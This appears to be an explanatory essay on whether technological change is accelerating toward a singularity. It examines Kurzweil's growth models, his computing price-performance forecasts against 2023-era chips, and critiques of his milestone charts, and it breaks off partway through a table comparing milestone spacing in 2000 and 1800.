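# Is Technological Change Accelerating Toward a Singularity? The Evidence For and Against

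## What does it mean to say that technology is accelerating toward a singularity?

The technological singularity is a hypothesised point at which technological change becomes so fast that human affairs cannot continue as before. One argument for expecting it is that technology has historically improved exponentially and the rate of improvement is itself rising, so if this trend continues, the singularity will arrive within decades. Critics respond that proponents chose technologies that fit the trend and left out slower ones such as spaceflight. The debate is decades old but has recently intensified, with several technology executives announcing in 2026 that the singularity had already begun.

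Much of the debate depends on how writers define "exponential" and "singularity". Both words have exact meanings in mathematics and looser ones in conversation, and the argument for a singularity looks stronger than it is when a writer switches between them.

### Where the idea came from

Discussions of the singularity usually start with a conversation reported second-hand. In *John von Neumann*, an obituary of the Hungarian-American mathematician, Ulam (1958) recalled that the two had talked about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes it was bringing to human life. They had the impression of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not go on. Ulam gave no date or growth curve and did not mention thinking machines.

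The idea that machines could drive this acceleration came from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) pointed out that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that outdid every human at intellectual work could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine before the twentieth century ended.

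In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science-fiction writer, applied von Neumann's term "singularity" to the mechanism Good had described. Vinge saw the creation of greater-than-human intelligence as the essence of the singularity, whereas von Neumann seemed to him to have still been thinking of normal progress. He wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030, a forecast based largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware.

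Kurzweil, an inventor, turned the idea back into a claim about history in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He argued that evolution and technology both build each stage with the tools of the previous one, so progress inherently speeds up. In his view, this leads to the singularity, which is change so rapid and profound that it amounts to "a rupture in the fabric of human history". His 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* brought the thesis to a much wider public.

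### Three claims under one name

By then the word had too many meanings. Sandberg (2009) counted nine in *An overview of models of technological singularity*. The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2007) sorted the discussion into three schools, a division that is more useful here.

The accelerating-change school, whose best-known member is Kurzweil, holds that technological change feeds on itself and so gets faster. In its strong form, it also holds that progress follows curves smooth enough to predict when particular technologies will arrive. The intelligence-explosion school follows Good in holding that minds that can improve minds set off a runaway feedback loop. The event-horizon school follows Vinge in holding that nobody can foresee what a smarter mind would do without being at least as smart.

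Yudkowsky argued that the modest versions of these claims support one another while the strong versions conflict. For example, someone might describe the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. They would be assuming that the world after superhuman AI is predictable, which the event-horizon school denies. They would also be assuming that superhuman designers would improve chips no faster than human ones did, which contradicts the idea of an intelligence explosion.

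The subject here is accelerating change, which needs its own evidence because either of the other claims could be true without it. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a recent version of Good's idea, describes feedback loops in which AI improves software, then chip technology, then chip production. Such loops could start even if technological change had not sped up over the past century. Sandberg describes a simpler case in which human intelligence stays fixed and machine intelligence rises by the same amount each year, so machines eventually overtake humans without any acceleration.

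### Five ways to grow

Let x be some measure of a technology, such as the number of calculations per second that a thousand dollars buys, let x₀ be its starting value, and let t be time in years.

Linear growth adds the same amount, a, every year: x = x₀ + at. Exponential growth adds the same percentage every year: x = x₀e^(gt), where e is the constant 2.718… and g is the growth rate. Its doubling time, about 0.69/g, never changes.

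In double exponential growth, the percentage growth rate itself grows exponentially, as g·e^(kt), so x = x₀·e^[(g/k)(e^(kt) − 1)]. Kurzweil favours this form and derives it in the book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), by assuming that the resources going into computing also grow exponentially.

In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises as the quantity itself grows. Sandberg writes the rule as dx/dt = gx^φ. If the exponent φ equals 1, growth is exponential. If φ is even slightly above 1, the solution is x = x₀/(1 − t/T)^(1/(φ−1)), which divides by zero at the date T. This makes hyperbolic growth the only one of the five with a real mathematical singularity.

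In logistic growth, a quantity x rises toward a ceiling, M. The physicist and forecaster Modis (2012) explains in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that the growth rate is proportional both to how far x has already grown and to how far it has left to grow. The formula is x = M/(1 + e^(−α(t − t₀))), where α sets the steepness and t₀ is the midpoint, after which growth slows.

All five curves in the table start at 1 and initially grow at 10% a year, compounded continuously. The double exponential's growth rate doubles every twenty years, the hyperbolic curve has φ = 1.25, and the logistic curve has a ceiling of 20.

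| Kind of growth | Year 0 | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 30 | Year 40 | Yearly rate at year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2.5% |
| Exponential | 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 20 | 55 | 10% |
| Double exponential | 1 | 3.3 | 18 | 196 | 5,700 | 28% |
| Hyperbolic | 1 | 3.2 | 16 | 256 | infinite | 40% |
| Logistic | 1 | 2.6 | 6.0 | 11 | 16 | 4.7% |

After ten years the exponential and logistic curves are almost the same, although the logistic curve will eventually level off. The double exponential and the hyperbola stay close for twenty years, and then the hyperbola becomes infinite while the double exponential becomes very large but stays finite. Because real data are noisy, a good fit to the early part of a curve is weak evidence of which kind of growth produced the data.

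### What counts as acceleration

The last column matters most for the argument. A singularity argument depends on acceleration in the sense of a rising percentage rate of improvement. A technology that improves by 30% every year is not accelerating in this sense, even though its absolute gains grow. From a starting value of 100, it gains 30 in the first year and about 414 in the eleventh, which it begins at about 1,379, but its doubling time stays at 2.6 years.

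Kurzweil's best-known figure shows how easily the two senses are confused. In his 2001 essay, he says the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will bring on the order of 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 pace. The sum works if each decade's progress is twice as fast as the last: 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460. But if yearly progress doubles every ten years, total progress in the long run grows exponentially at a steady rate of about 7% a year. The 20,000-year figure therefore requires no acceleration in percentage terms, although Kurzweil's further claim that growth is "double" exponential does.

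Analysts tell the two apart with a logarithmic plot, in which equal distances up the vertical axis stand for equal multiples, so 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced. The time axis stays linear. The logarithm of x₀e^(gt) is log x₀ + gt, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line with slope g, and faster exponential growth as a steeper line. A rising growth rate bends the line upward. A logistic curve starts out straight and then flattens.

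The time axis has to stay linear. Some famous charts of evolutionary and technological history use logarithmic scales on both axes, so a straight line on them means something else. When a critic extended one of Kurzweil's charts of this type into the future, Kurzweil (2006) called the extension "utterly invalid" in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*.

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Walsh (2016) notes that exponential growth in intelligence depends entirely on the scale, since the same growth is linear if intelligence is measured logarithmically. This is hardly a problem for measures with settled units, such as dollars per watt or calculations per second, but it is a serious one for "intelligence" or "progress." Without an agreed unit, a percentage growth rate has no definite meaning, and the choice of scale can determine whether growth appears to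 accelerate.

### No knee and no infinity

Kurzweil has often described exponential growth as slow and almost unnoticeable until the "knee of the curve", after which it becomes explosive. A blogger objected in a 2005 post, *singularity is near*, that exponential curves have no knees. Changing the scale of the graph moves the apparent bend. It always sits near the right-hand edge, so people at any date will think it has just happened.

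The 10% exponential in the table gains nine-tenths of its final height in the last 23 years, whether the graph covers fifty years or five hundred. Modis makes the same objection with a logarithmic plot, on which the curve is a straight line with no bend to single out.

Kurzweil conceded in a 2006 reply that an exponential "looks the same everywhere", but argued that its consequences vary. When the early internet grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared, but when it later grew from 10 million to 80 million, it changed the world. That is a reasonable answer, and it means that a steady exponential can have sudden effects. But the threshold then depends on how many connected computers it takes to alter ordinary life, which can't be determined from the growth rate.

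Modis tries to estimate the threshold at which growth begins to have serious social impact, assuming that every exponential is the early part of a logistic curve. In three cases (American oil production, transistors on Intel's chips and world population), Modis places this threshold at 7 to 13% of the eventual ceiling. At most a fourteenfold increase would then remain, which is too little for a singularity. The ceiling is the weak point, because Modis constrained the chip curve to level off by the late 2020s rather than finding a ceiling in the data. The small remaining factor is therefore partly an assumption. Even so, past exponential growth does not show that the ceiling is far away.

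The name can also misleadingly suggest that progress will become infinite. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of Kurzweil's forecasts, traces it to the point where a mathematical function breaks down, usually by going to infinity, and treats the rate of progress as the function. Walsh notes that 1/(1 − t) has a true singularity at t = 1, whereas 2^t, the kind of growth that many proponents argue for, is finite at every date. A double exponential never reaches infinity either. Kurzweil agrees here too. He wrote in 2001 that growth rates "remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large", and in the 2005 appendix that infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world of apparently finite matter and energy. The singularity in this version is a limit on people's ability to follow the change, which is much vaguer than a mathematical singularity.

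A formula that runs to infinity can still be useful. Sandberg argues that a hyperbolic curve may describe growth accurately for a long time and then fail as its critical date approaches, because some factor outside the model takes over. The date would then mark a change in the pattern of growth, but the formula would not show what kind of change, and it could be a slowdown.

### The claims to be tested

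The argument from history comes down to three claims, and each needs the one before it.

1. Many technologies improve exponentially. On a logarithmic plot their records should be roughly straight over long periods.
2. Their rates of improvement are rising. The same records should bend upward, and should go on doing so in data gathered after someone first pointed out the bend.
3. The rise is general enough to lead to a rupture. One accelerating technology would not establish this, since people spend their money and time on many things that computers have so far barely changed. Nor would general acceleration settle it. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, cites the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts both acceleration and the coming of superhuman intelligence and yet sees no reason to think this step any more important than earlier ones in the history of complex systems.

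## Does computing follow the accelerating curve that Kurzweil drew?

Computing is the best place to look for a rising rate of improvement because its output is measurable and its records go back more than a century. Kurzweil's 2001 essay also gave a formula for computing's future progress, which anyone can now compare with the chips on sale.

Kurzweil argues that computing capability grows in proportion to itself because engineers design new chips on existing computers. As computing becomes more cost-effective, people also spend more on improving it, and he argues that this second positive feedback makes the rate of exponential growth itself grow exponentially.

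Kurzweil accepts that each "paradigm", such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, follows an S-curve and eventually reaches its limit. He argues that as one approaches its limit, another takes over, so the successive S-curves add up to continuing exponential growth. He counts five paradigms in computing: the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 US census, the relay machines of the Second World War, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. He expected the fifth to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to succeed it.

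As evidence, Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000, in constant dollars, of 49 well-known calculators and computers from the twentieth century. On a logarithmic scale, the plot curved upward. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. Those doubling times correspond to yearly improvements of 26%, 41% and 100%, so this would be acceleration in the strict sense.

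### How much progress fits into a century

In the essay, Kurzweil also claims that the pace of technology as a whole doubles every decade. He therefore expected the twenty-first century to bring 20,000 years' worth of progress, with the first 100 years' worth taking only 25 years.

These figures are too high for a steady doubling. If the rate of progress doubles smoothly every decade, as 2^(t/10), the total after t years is (10/ln 2) × (2^(t/10) − 1) years' worth of progress at the starting rate. That total is 67 after 25 years, 100 after 30 years, and about 14,800 after a century.

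Counting every year of a decade at the rate of progress reached only at its end gives Kurzweil's figures, as in the earlier sum of 20,460 years. The first 25 years then count as (10 × 2) + (10 × 4) + (5 × 8) = 100 years of progress. His figures could also be reached if the doubling time itself shortened, as he believes it does. But that is an additional claim, and since "progress" in general has no agreed unit, the evidence for it has to come from something measurable, such as computing power.

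### The model behind the curve

Kurzweil's model of computing has three quantities: computing power per unit cost (V), knowledge of how to build computers (W), and spending on computation (N). In the simplest version, which leaves out spending, computing power is proportional to knowledge, V = c₁W, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, dW/dt = c₂V. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, whose solution is ordinary exponential growth, W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t).

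To produce the upward bend, Kurzweil lets spending grow exponentially, N = c₃e^(c₄t), and makes the growth of knowledge depend on the total amount of computation, dW/dt = c₂NV. The essay's solution, V = a(b^(ct))^(dt), is not the double exponential he calls it, because raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents and gives a·b^(cdt²). Its percentage growth rate therefore rises by a fixed number of points each year. If the rate starts at 10% and reaches 20% after twenty years, it reaches 60% after a century under the essay's formula, compared with 320% under a true double exponential.

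The slip is only in the algebra. The equations do lead to a double exponential, because the growth rate of W is c₁c₂N and N rises exponentially. Kurzweil's 2005 appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, gives the correct form of the solution.

More seriously, the correct solution does not fit the history of spending on computation. The model makes the growth rate of knowledge proportional to spending. In the essay's data, the doubling time fell from three years to one, so the continuously compounded growth rate tripled, and spending should have tripled too. It actually rose from very little to about a trillion dollars a year, by Kurzweil's own figure in the appendix. Each dollar must have bought less and less improvement, which is consistent with chipmakers needing more and more researchers to sustain Moore's law.

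### Everything depends on the exponent

The model assumes that knowledge grows at a rate exactly proportional to existing knowledge. A more general rule is dW/dt = cW^φ, the hyperbolic rule from the first section with φ free to take any value. The exponent φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps produce more, and the percentage growth rate is cW^(φ−1).

In the new case, φ is below 1 and the growth rate falls as knowledge accumulates. In each row of the table, growth starts at 10% a year, compounded continuously.

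| φ | Years to grow a hundredfold | Yearly growth rate by then | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 180 | 1% | Growth keeps slowing |
| 1 | 46 | 10% | The rate stays the same |
| 1.5 | 18 | 100% | Infinity in year 20 |

The result still depends on φ when the model includes spending. Suppose dW/dt = cNW^φ, where W is knowledge and N is spending, which grows at a steady rate n. When φ equals 1, knowledge follows Kurzweil's double exponential. When φ is below 1, knowledge settles into exponential growth at the rate n/(1 − φ). If φ is 0.5 and spending grows by 10% a year, knowledge growth settles at 20% a year, so exponentially growing budgets are not enough to produce acceleration.

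Kurzweil calls his assumption conservative because innovations multiply one another's effects. If a more efficient wiring method and a better processor design each raise a computer's speed by some factor, the total gain is the product of the two. This is a fair argument for a higher φ. But engineers usually find the easy improvements first, and doubling a computer's speed doesn't double how fast they learn if they are waiting for experiments, factories or each other. We can't tell from the algebra which effect is stronger.

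Kurzweil's appendix also derives the curve by treating knowledge as a network whose value to each member grows with the logarithm of its size. This gives dW/dt = W + W ln W, whose solution is a double exponential even if spending stays flat. But he arrived at the W ln W term partly because it matched the trend he already saw in the data, so the match is weak support for it. If he had instead let the value of the network grow with the square of its size, a rule he rejects as overstated, the equation would have had a singularity.

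### Moore's law and its many versions

The best-known evidence for exponential growth in computing is Moore's law, but its meaning has changed several times. *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (Tuomi, 2002) traces the changes. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, observed that the number of components on the chips with the lowest cost per component was doubling every year. In 1975 he predicted that the doubling would slow to about every two years by the end of the decade. He also began counting components on the most complex chips instead of the most economical ones.

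During the 1980s people began quoting a doubling time of 18 months, and in the 1990s they applied it to processor power and then to computing power at a fixed cost. Tuomi concluded that Moore's law "never was valid" and had become popular partly because people could interpret it flexibly and choose data that fit it.

In his 1975 review, Moore calculated that chips had grown 20-fold in area since 1959 and that finer components had raised density 32-fold, which together explained a 640-fold increase in components per chip. He attributed a further factor of 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", which brought the total to 64,000, close to his original forecast of 65,000. But the memory chip he cited held only 16,384 bits, and Intel's first 64-kilobit device came out in 1979. Mollick (2006) also found that the law's actual performance did not match the glowing descriptions of it.

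Kurzweil replied to Tuomi in 2003, but his 2001 essay had already made the distinction that helps him most. It treats Moore's law as one paradigm among five and tracks computational speed per unit cost, which also captures better processor design. A quantity that doubles every two years instead of every year still grows exponentially, so Tuomi's criticism barely weakens the claim that computing improved exponentially.

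The differences between versions of Moore's law especially weaken the claim that computing progress is accelerating. Detecting acceleration requires distinguishing a doubling time of three years from one of two years or one, and the versions differ by nearly as much. Moore also revised his doubling time from one year to two, whereas acceleration would require it to get shorter.

Kurzweil got from transistor counts that double every two years to computing power that doubles every year by assuming that smaller circuits would also run faster. Twice as many transistors, each switching twice as fast, would give four times the computing power every two years. This described the 1990s reasonably well. But in the mid-2000s, clock speeds largely stopped rising because faster chips ran too hot, and designers turned to running more calculations in parallel.

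The roboticist Brooks later judged that Moore's law was over after a "solid fifty year run", which agrees well with Kurzweil's forecast that it would end by 2019. Kurzweil was less successful in predicting what would replace it. The nanotube circuits he expected did not take over, and much of the recent gain has come from silicon chips designed for neural network arithmetic.

### The forecast for 2023

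Kurzweil fitted the following formula to the twentieth-century data:

Calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

This is a true double exponential, unlike the essay's solution to the model. It gives about 2.5 × 10⁹ for 2000, 1.1 × 10¹⁶ for 2023 and 1.1 × 10¹⁷ for 2026. Its doubling time shrinks from about 14 months in 2000 to 11 months in 2023.

In his essay, Kurzweil used the curve to date several milestones. He estimated that a human brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. He forecast that this much computing power would cost $1,000 around 2023 and one cent around 2037. The combined power of ten billion brains would cost $1,000 around 2049 and one cent around 2059.

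In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil wrote that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as it had in 2005. Reports of the absolute figure differ. In Bessemer's interview *AI escape velocity*, he put the latest machine on his chart, a Google computer, at 130 billion calculations per second per dollar, and the Singju Post's transcript of a talk has the same number. The transcript of Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024) has 135 billion. Honigmann's review of the book gives 12 million for 2005 and 48 billion for "today".

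The first figure fits best with the others. Multiplying 12 million by 11,200 gives 134 billion. Dividing 130 billion by Kurzweil's 1939 figure of 0.000007 gives a 19-quadrillion-fold rise, close to the 20 quadrillion he mentioned to Bessemer. The Science Friday transcript has a 75-quadrillion-fold rise instead, which would mean about half a trillion calculations per dollar. He gave that number in the talk for a new Nvidia chip, so he had probably combined figures for two machines.

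In 2023, a dollar bought 130 billion calculations per second, so $1,000 bought 1.3 × 10¹⁴, about eighty times less than the formula predicted. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) also finds that Kurzweil's own data fell short by two orders of magnitude. Converting to year-2000 dollars would shrink the gap by less than a factor of two. The miss looks smaller in terms of time, because the formula reaches 1.3 × 10¹⁴ in 2017, about six years earlier.

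The gap was also widening. Under the formula, computing power per dollar would have risen about 220,000-fold between 2005 and 2023, but Kurzweil reports a rise of 11,200-fold. The reported rise works out to a doubling every sixteen months, which matches the doubling time Kurzweil gives in the book. That is slower than the yearly doubling he reported in 2001, although the formula implied that growth would keep accelerating.

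### What counts as a calculation?

How far computing misses Kurzweil's curve depends heavily on the precision of the numbers used. A computer can store a number in 32 bits, which allows about seven significant digits, or in 8 bits, which allows only 256 values. Circuits for shorter numbers are smaller, so a chip can hold more of them and do more calculations per second. Scientific simulations often require the longer numbers, while neural networks usually work with the shorter ones.

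Chipmakers also quote higher speeds for the special case where half the numbers in a calculation are zeros the chip can skip. The table compares hardware at roughly 2023 prices with the forecast of 1.1 × 10¹⁶. The RTX 4090 is a $1,600 Nvidia graphics card, the H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip that cost about $30,600, and the TPU v5e is the Google chip on Kurzweil's chart.

| Hardware | Kind of calculation | Per second per $1,000 | Shortfall |
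|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 32-bit, general-purpose | 5.2 × 10¹³ | 210-fold |
| RTX 4090 | 8-bit, neural-network | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ | 26-fold |
| RTX 4090 | 8-bit, neural-network, half zeros | 8.3 × 10¹⁴ | 13-fold |
| H100 | 8-bit, neural-network, half zeros | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 83-fold |
| TPU v5e | 8-bit, neural-network | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 83-fold |

A single graphics card can fall short of the forecast by a factor of 13 or 210, depending on which calculations are counted. Counting 4-bit calculations would narrow the gap further but not close it.

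Kurzweil made an allowance for specialised hardware. In the 2001 essay he explained that his figures from 2000 onward assume neural-network calculations, which he expected to be at least a hundred times cheaper than conventional ones. Google built this chip for neural networks, and its figure already includes the savings from specialised, low-precision hardware. Multiplying that figure by 100 would put it almost exactly on target, but would count those savings twice.

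The allowance makes more sense for general-purpose arithmetic. If the forecast of 1.1 × 10¹⁶ refers to neural-network calculations, it implies about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ conventional ones. The graphics card's 32-bit figure is about half of that, which is a good result for a forecast made 22 years earlier. On this reading, Kurzweil overestimated the advantage of specialised hardware, which on the same card is eightfold, or sixteenfold counting the zeros, rather than a hundredfold.

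This reading supports much of the forecast but not the acceleration. To get from 2.5 × 10⁹ conventional calculations in 2000 to 1.1 × 10¹⁴ in 2023, computing power per dollar had to double only every 18 months, which is slower than the yearly doubling Kurzweil reported for the 1990s. The curve keeps bending upward after 2000 only because the unit changes from conventional calculations to cheaper ones.

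For 2026, the formula requires 110 trillion calculations per second per dollar, about 220 times the half-trillion that Kurzweil quoted for Nvidia's chip in 2024. A $40,000 chip would have to perform more than four billion billion calculations per second. Current chips differ from one another by far less than a factor of 220. For example, SemiAnalysis finds that Google's chips deliver up to 50% more performance per dollar than Nvidia's B200 and B300 when running AI models with 8-bit numbers.

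Even the jump from 130 billion to half a trillion may have little to do with better hardware. Suppose the new chip was the B200, which Nvidia announced in 2024 with a headline speed of 20 quadrillion calculations per second. At $40,000, that is exactly half a trillion per dollar. But that speed is for 4-bit numbers, half of them zeros, and each of these conventions doubles the count. Measured the same way as the Google chip, the B200 would do about 125 billion per dollar, which is no better than the Google chip.

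Shorter numbers have made useful neural networks cheaper to run, but this source of progress can't last long. Going from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings, and only two more are possible before a number has a single bit. SemiAnalysis also reports that models on Nvidia's chips already lose some quality when they run with 4-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones.

### A bend or a break?

Other researchers have also found that progress in computing sped up over the long run. *Superexponential Long-Term Trends in Information Technology*, a 2011 paper by Nagy, Farmer, Trancik and a colleague, uses statistical tests, which are better evidence than a curve drawn by eye through famous machines. It covers six measures of progress in storing, transmitting and processing information, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. For all six, the tests rejected growth at a constant exponential rate but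 did not reject growth with shrinking doubling times.

It still leaves open when the acceleration took place. In his 2007 paper *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the economist William Nordhaus estimated that computer performance had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since manual calculation. He found a major break in the trend around the Second World War, when electronic machines began to replace mechanical ones. A statistician would also reject a constant growth rate over the whole period if the trend were two straight lines, a shallow one followed by a steep one, that met in the 1940s.

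A smooth bend and a single break can fit the same past data quite well. A smooth bend implies that doubling times should keep shrinking, whereas a single break implies that growth should stay at its new rate unless there is another change as important as the switch to electronics.

Kurzweil's recent chart looks more like the steady growth that follows a break than like an accelerating curve. It starts in 1939, and he describes the trend as "a roughly straight line" on a logarithmic scale. He told Bessemer that it was "an absolute straight line" and that computing power per dollar had increased by the same amount every year for 80 years. Based on his figures, computing power per dollar doubled about every 19 or 20 months between 1939 and 2005 and every 16 months between 2005 and 2023. That is a slight acceleration, and the move to 8-bit numbers accounts for at least some of it. The change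 is much smaller than the fall in doubling time from three years to one that he reported in 2001.

Kurzweil's statement of the law has changed along with the chart. In 2001, he included in the law of accelerating returns the claim that the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially. In the introduction to his 2024 book, he describes the law as the tendency of information technologies to get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. Steady exponential growth would satisfy this later version.

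Studies of recent chips find even slower growth. *Trends in GPU Price-Performance*, by Hobbhahn and Besiroglu for the research group Epoch AI, found that performance per dollar doubled about every two and a half years across 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, it would have risen about 150-fold over the eighteen years in which Kurzweil reports an 11,200-fold increase. The roughly 75-fold gap must come from differences in what the two trends cover, including Kurzweil's switch from conventional processors to AI chips and from longer numbers to 8-bit ones.

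Defenders of the accelerating curve reply that such studies cover too short a period. Each paradigm slows as it matures, so data from the past fifteen years may capture the late phase of one S-curve and miss the start of the next. They add that mass production can make chips cheaper even when their speed stalls. The argument has some force, since anyone who extrapolated from mechanical calculators in 1935 would have badly underestimated progress over the next thirty years.

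But if every slowdown is only a pause before the next paradigm, no slowdown can count against the theory. The years from 2005 to 2023 are a fairer test than the defenders allow, because they include the kind of change Kurzweil had in mind, from conventional processors to massively parallel chips designed for AI. Even with that change, growth fell about twentyfold short of his formula. The next few years will make it easier to tell which view is right, because the formula predicts a rise of about 260-fold from 2023 to 2030, while doubling every two and a half years would give sevenfold.

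### What plotting only the best machines does

The 2001 plot used famous machines, while the 2024 chart shows the best price-performance achieved at each date. The 2024 method is sensible for showing what money can buy, but it also changes the shape of the curve.

A chart that plots only record-breaking machines can never go down. A period without a new record appears as a gap between points, which readers fill in with a rising line, so stagnation is hard to see. Errors also push the curve upward, because a machine with an overstated speed or an understated price is more likely to set a record.

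Market growth has a similar effect. Suppose that computers vary in price-performance around a typical value, with a standard deviation of a factor of three. On average, the best of five models would be between three and four times better than the typical one, and the best of five hundred would be about 28 times better. If the number of models on sale grew from five to five hundred, the record would rise almost eightfold even if the typical computer did not improve.

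Eightfold is only three doublings, compared with 54 on Kurzweil's chart since 1939, so choosing the best machines can't explain the exponential growth. That choice matters more for acceleration, which depends on fairly small changes in slope. If the number of competing models grew quickly in some decades and slowly in others, the line through the record-setting machines could bend without any change in the underlying rate of improvement.

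Whether the line bends matters little for forecasts of the next few years but a great deal for later ones. If computing power started at 130 billion calculations per dollar in 2023 and doubled every sixteen months, $1,000 would buy the power of one brain, as Kurzweil estimated it in 2001, around 2033, ten years later than he forecast. It would buy the power of ten billion brains around 2077, rather than in 2049 as he forecast. With a doubling time of two and a half years, the dates would be about 2041 and 2124.

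The delay also affects the date of the singularity. Kurzweil chose 2045 because he expected that year's new computers to be a billion times more powerful than all human brains combined. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* points out that he should compare human brainpower with all the hardware in existence, not just one year's production. It also finds no clear reason to set the threshold at a billionfold advantage, since far smaller advantages in the early 2030s would already be disruptive.

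That level of production assumed about 10²⁶ calculations per second for $1,000 by the mid-2040s. *Halfway to the Singularity* projects at most 10¹⁹ by 2045, and more likely 10¹⁵ or 10¹⁶. The low end looks too pessimistic, since even a doubling time of two and a half years would give about 6 × 10¹⁶, but the high end is only one ten-millionth of what Kurzweil needed. Kurzweil kept the 2045 date in the 2024 book.

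## Do lists of historic milestones show that change is speeding up?

To argue that change in general is accelerating, and not just computing, Kurzweil used a chart of major events from the origin of life to the personal computer. The chart shows only the time between one event and the next, not any measure of output, so whether change appears to speed up depends on which events count as major.

### The chart and its fifteen lists

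In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil plotted about twenty events, including the Cambrian explosion, the first primates, spoken language, agriculture, printing and the telephone. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the number of years until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic because the gaps range from two billion years, between the origin of life and the first complex cells, to fourteen years, between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. The points lie close to a straight line, which Kurzweil interprets as continual acceleration.

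The biologist PZ Myers objected that the biological milestones follow our own ancestry. The chart narrows from mammals to primates to humans, but a similar series of branchings led to cows, whose ancestry matches ours for the first few billion years. World of Weird Things' *ray kurzweil's exponential mythology* raises the same objection to the technological end of the chart, which includes the personal computer but not spaceflight or the Moon landing.

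Leaving out the Moon landing has little effect on the chart. An extra milestone that halved a gap would lower a point by about a third of the distance between neighbouring powers of ten, on an axis that covers more than eight of them. Such small shifts don't remove the line, so a few odd choices can't have created it. For the same reason, the chart can't show whether change became twice as fast or half as fast over the past century.

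Kurzweil had already answered the charge that the choice of events was arbitrary in the book. He plotted together fifteen lists of key events from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History, the astronomer Carl Sagan and the Nobel-winning biochemist Paul Boyer. The lists disagreed about events and dates, which made the line thicker, but the trend was the same. He then showed a cleaner version by Modis, the critic of exponential forecasts from the first section, who had merged similar events from thirteen sources into 28 "canonical milestones".

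### Why the line is straight

Suppose a list contains four events that happened 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 years ago. The gaps between them are 500, 250 and 125 years. Each gap is half the age of the event that begins it, so when the gaps are plotted against those ages on logarithmic axes, the three points fall on a straight line.

The same is true of any list with the same number of events in each tenfold range of ages. If each event is r times as old as the next, the gap after an event of age s is s(1 − 1/r). Taking logarithms gives log(gap) = log s + log(1 − 1/r), a straight line with a slope of 1 whatever r is. Small irregularities hardly show, because the gap after an event can never be longer than the event's age, which keeps every point below the diagonal.

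The 28 milestones in Modis (2022), *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, follow this pattern closely. They run from the Big Bang, which Modis puts 15.5 billion years before 2000, to the internet and the sequencing of the human genome, five years before 2000. On average, each milestone is 2.25 times as old as the next, so the list has a little less than one milestone per doubling of age.

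If the list is complete and its entries are equally important, this spacing reflects real acceleration. But people's memories could produce the same spacing even if history had not accelerated. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, suggests that individuals and societies give equal amounts of memory to stretches of time that get longer the further back they lie. For example, the events of two to four lifetimes ago get about as much memory as those of four to eight lifetimes ago.

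Suppose that important events happen at a steady rate, and that the share of events historians remember after s years is proportional to 1/s. The number they remember from s to 2s years ago is then proportional to the integral of 1/s over that interval, which is ln 2 for every value of s. The remembered events would form a straight line on Kurzweil's chart, even though events never became more frequent.

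### Drawing the chart at another date

The journalist Kevin Drum noticed that Kurzweil's line stopped about thirty years before the book came out. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), he extended it to the previous month and found that major inventions should by then have been arriving about once a week. If the line was right, he wrote, the singularity should be imminent rather than forty years away.

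Kurzweil replied by email that a logarithmic axis of time before the present can't show the future, so the chart only shows that change accelerated in the past. In his later reply to the writer Kevin Kelly, he recommended forecasting with a different chart, which plots the time new communication technologies took to reach mass use against calendar years. Adoption times at least have a unit, but if the milestone chart isn't used for forecasting, it can't support a date for the singularity.

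Kelly objects in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium, that the chart would have looked the same at almost any time. If Benjamin Franklin had drawn it in 1800, it would have put the singularity in 1800. We can check this with four of Modis's milestones. The table gives the gap after each milestone as a share of the milestone's age. This share is constant if the chart's line is perfectly straight.

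| Milestone | Years to the next one | Share of age in 2000 | Share of age in 1800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel, writing | 2,470 | 50% | 52% |
| Democracy, city-states | 997 | 41% | 45% |
| Zero and decimals, fall of Rome | 901 | 63% | 73% |
| Printing press, scientific method | 316 | 59% | 93% |

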